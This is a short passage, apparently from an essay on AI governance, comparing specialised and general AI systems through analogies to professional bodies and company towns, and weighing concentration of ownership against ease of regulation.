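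**Cultural evolution.** Human societies have gradually divided work among professions, which develop their own standards and organisations to defend them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think specialised systems would encourage similar organisations, like those that set technical standards for the web. By contrast, they argue that company towns, where one employer also owned the houses and shops and often ran the schools, failed partly because no organisation could do all of those jobs well.

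But company towns also gave one owner too much power, and specialised software does not prevent that. One company could own a thousand narrow systems, all built on the same base model. A single general system is also easier to regulate, although a serious flaw that the regulator missed would affect everyone who depends on it.
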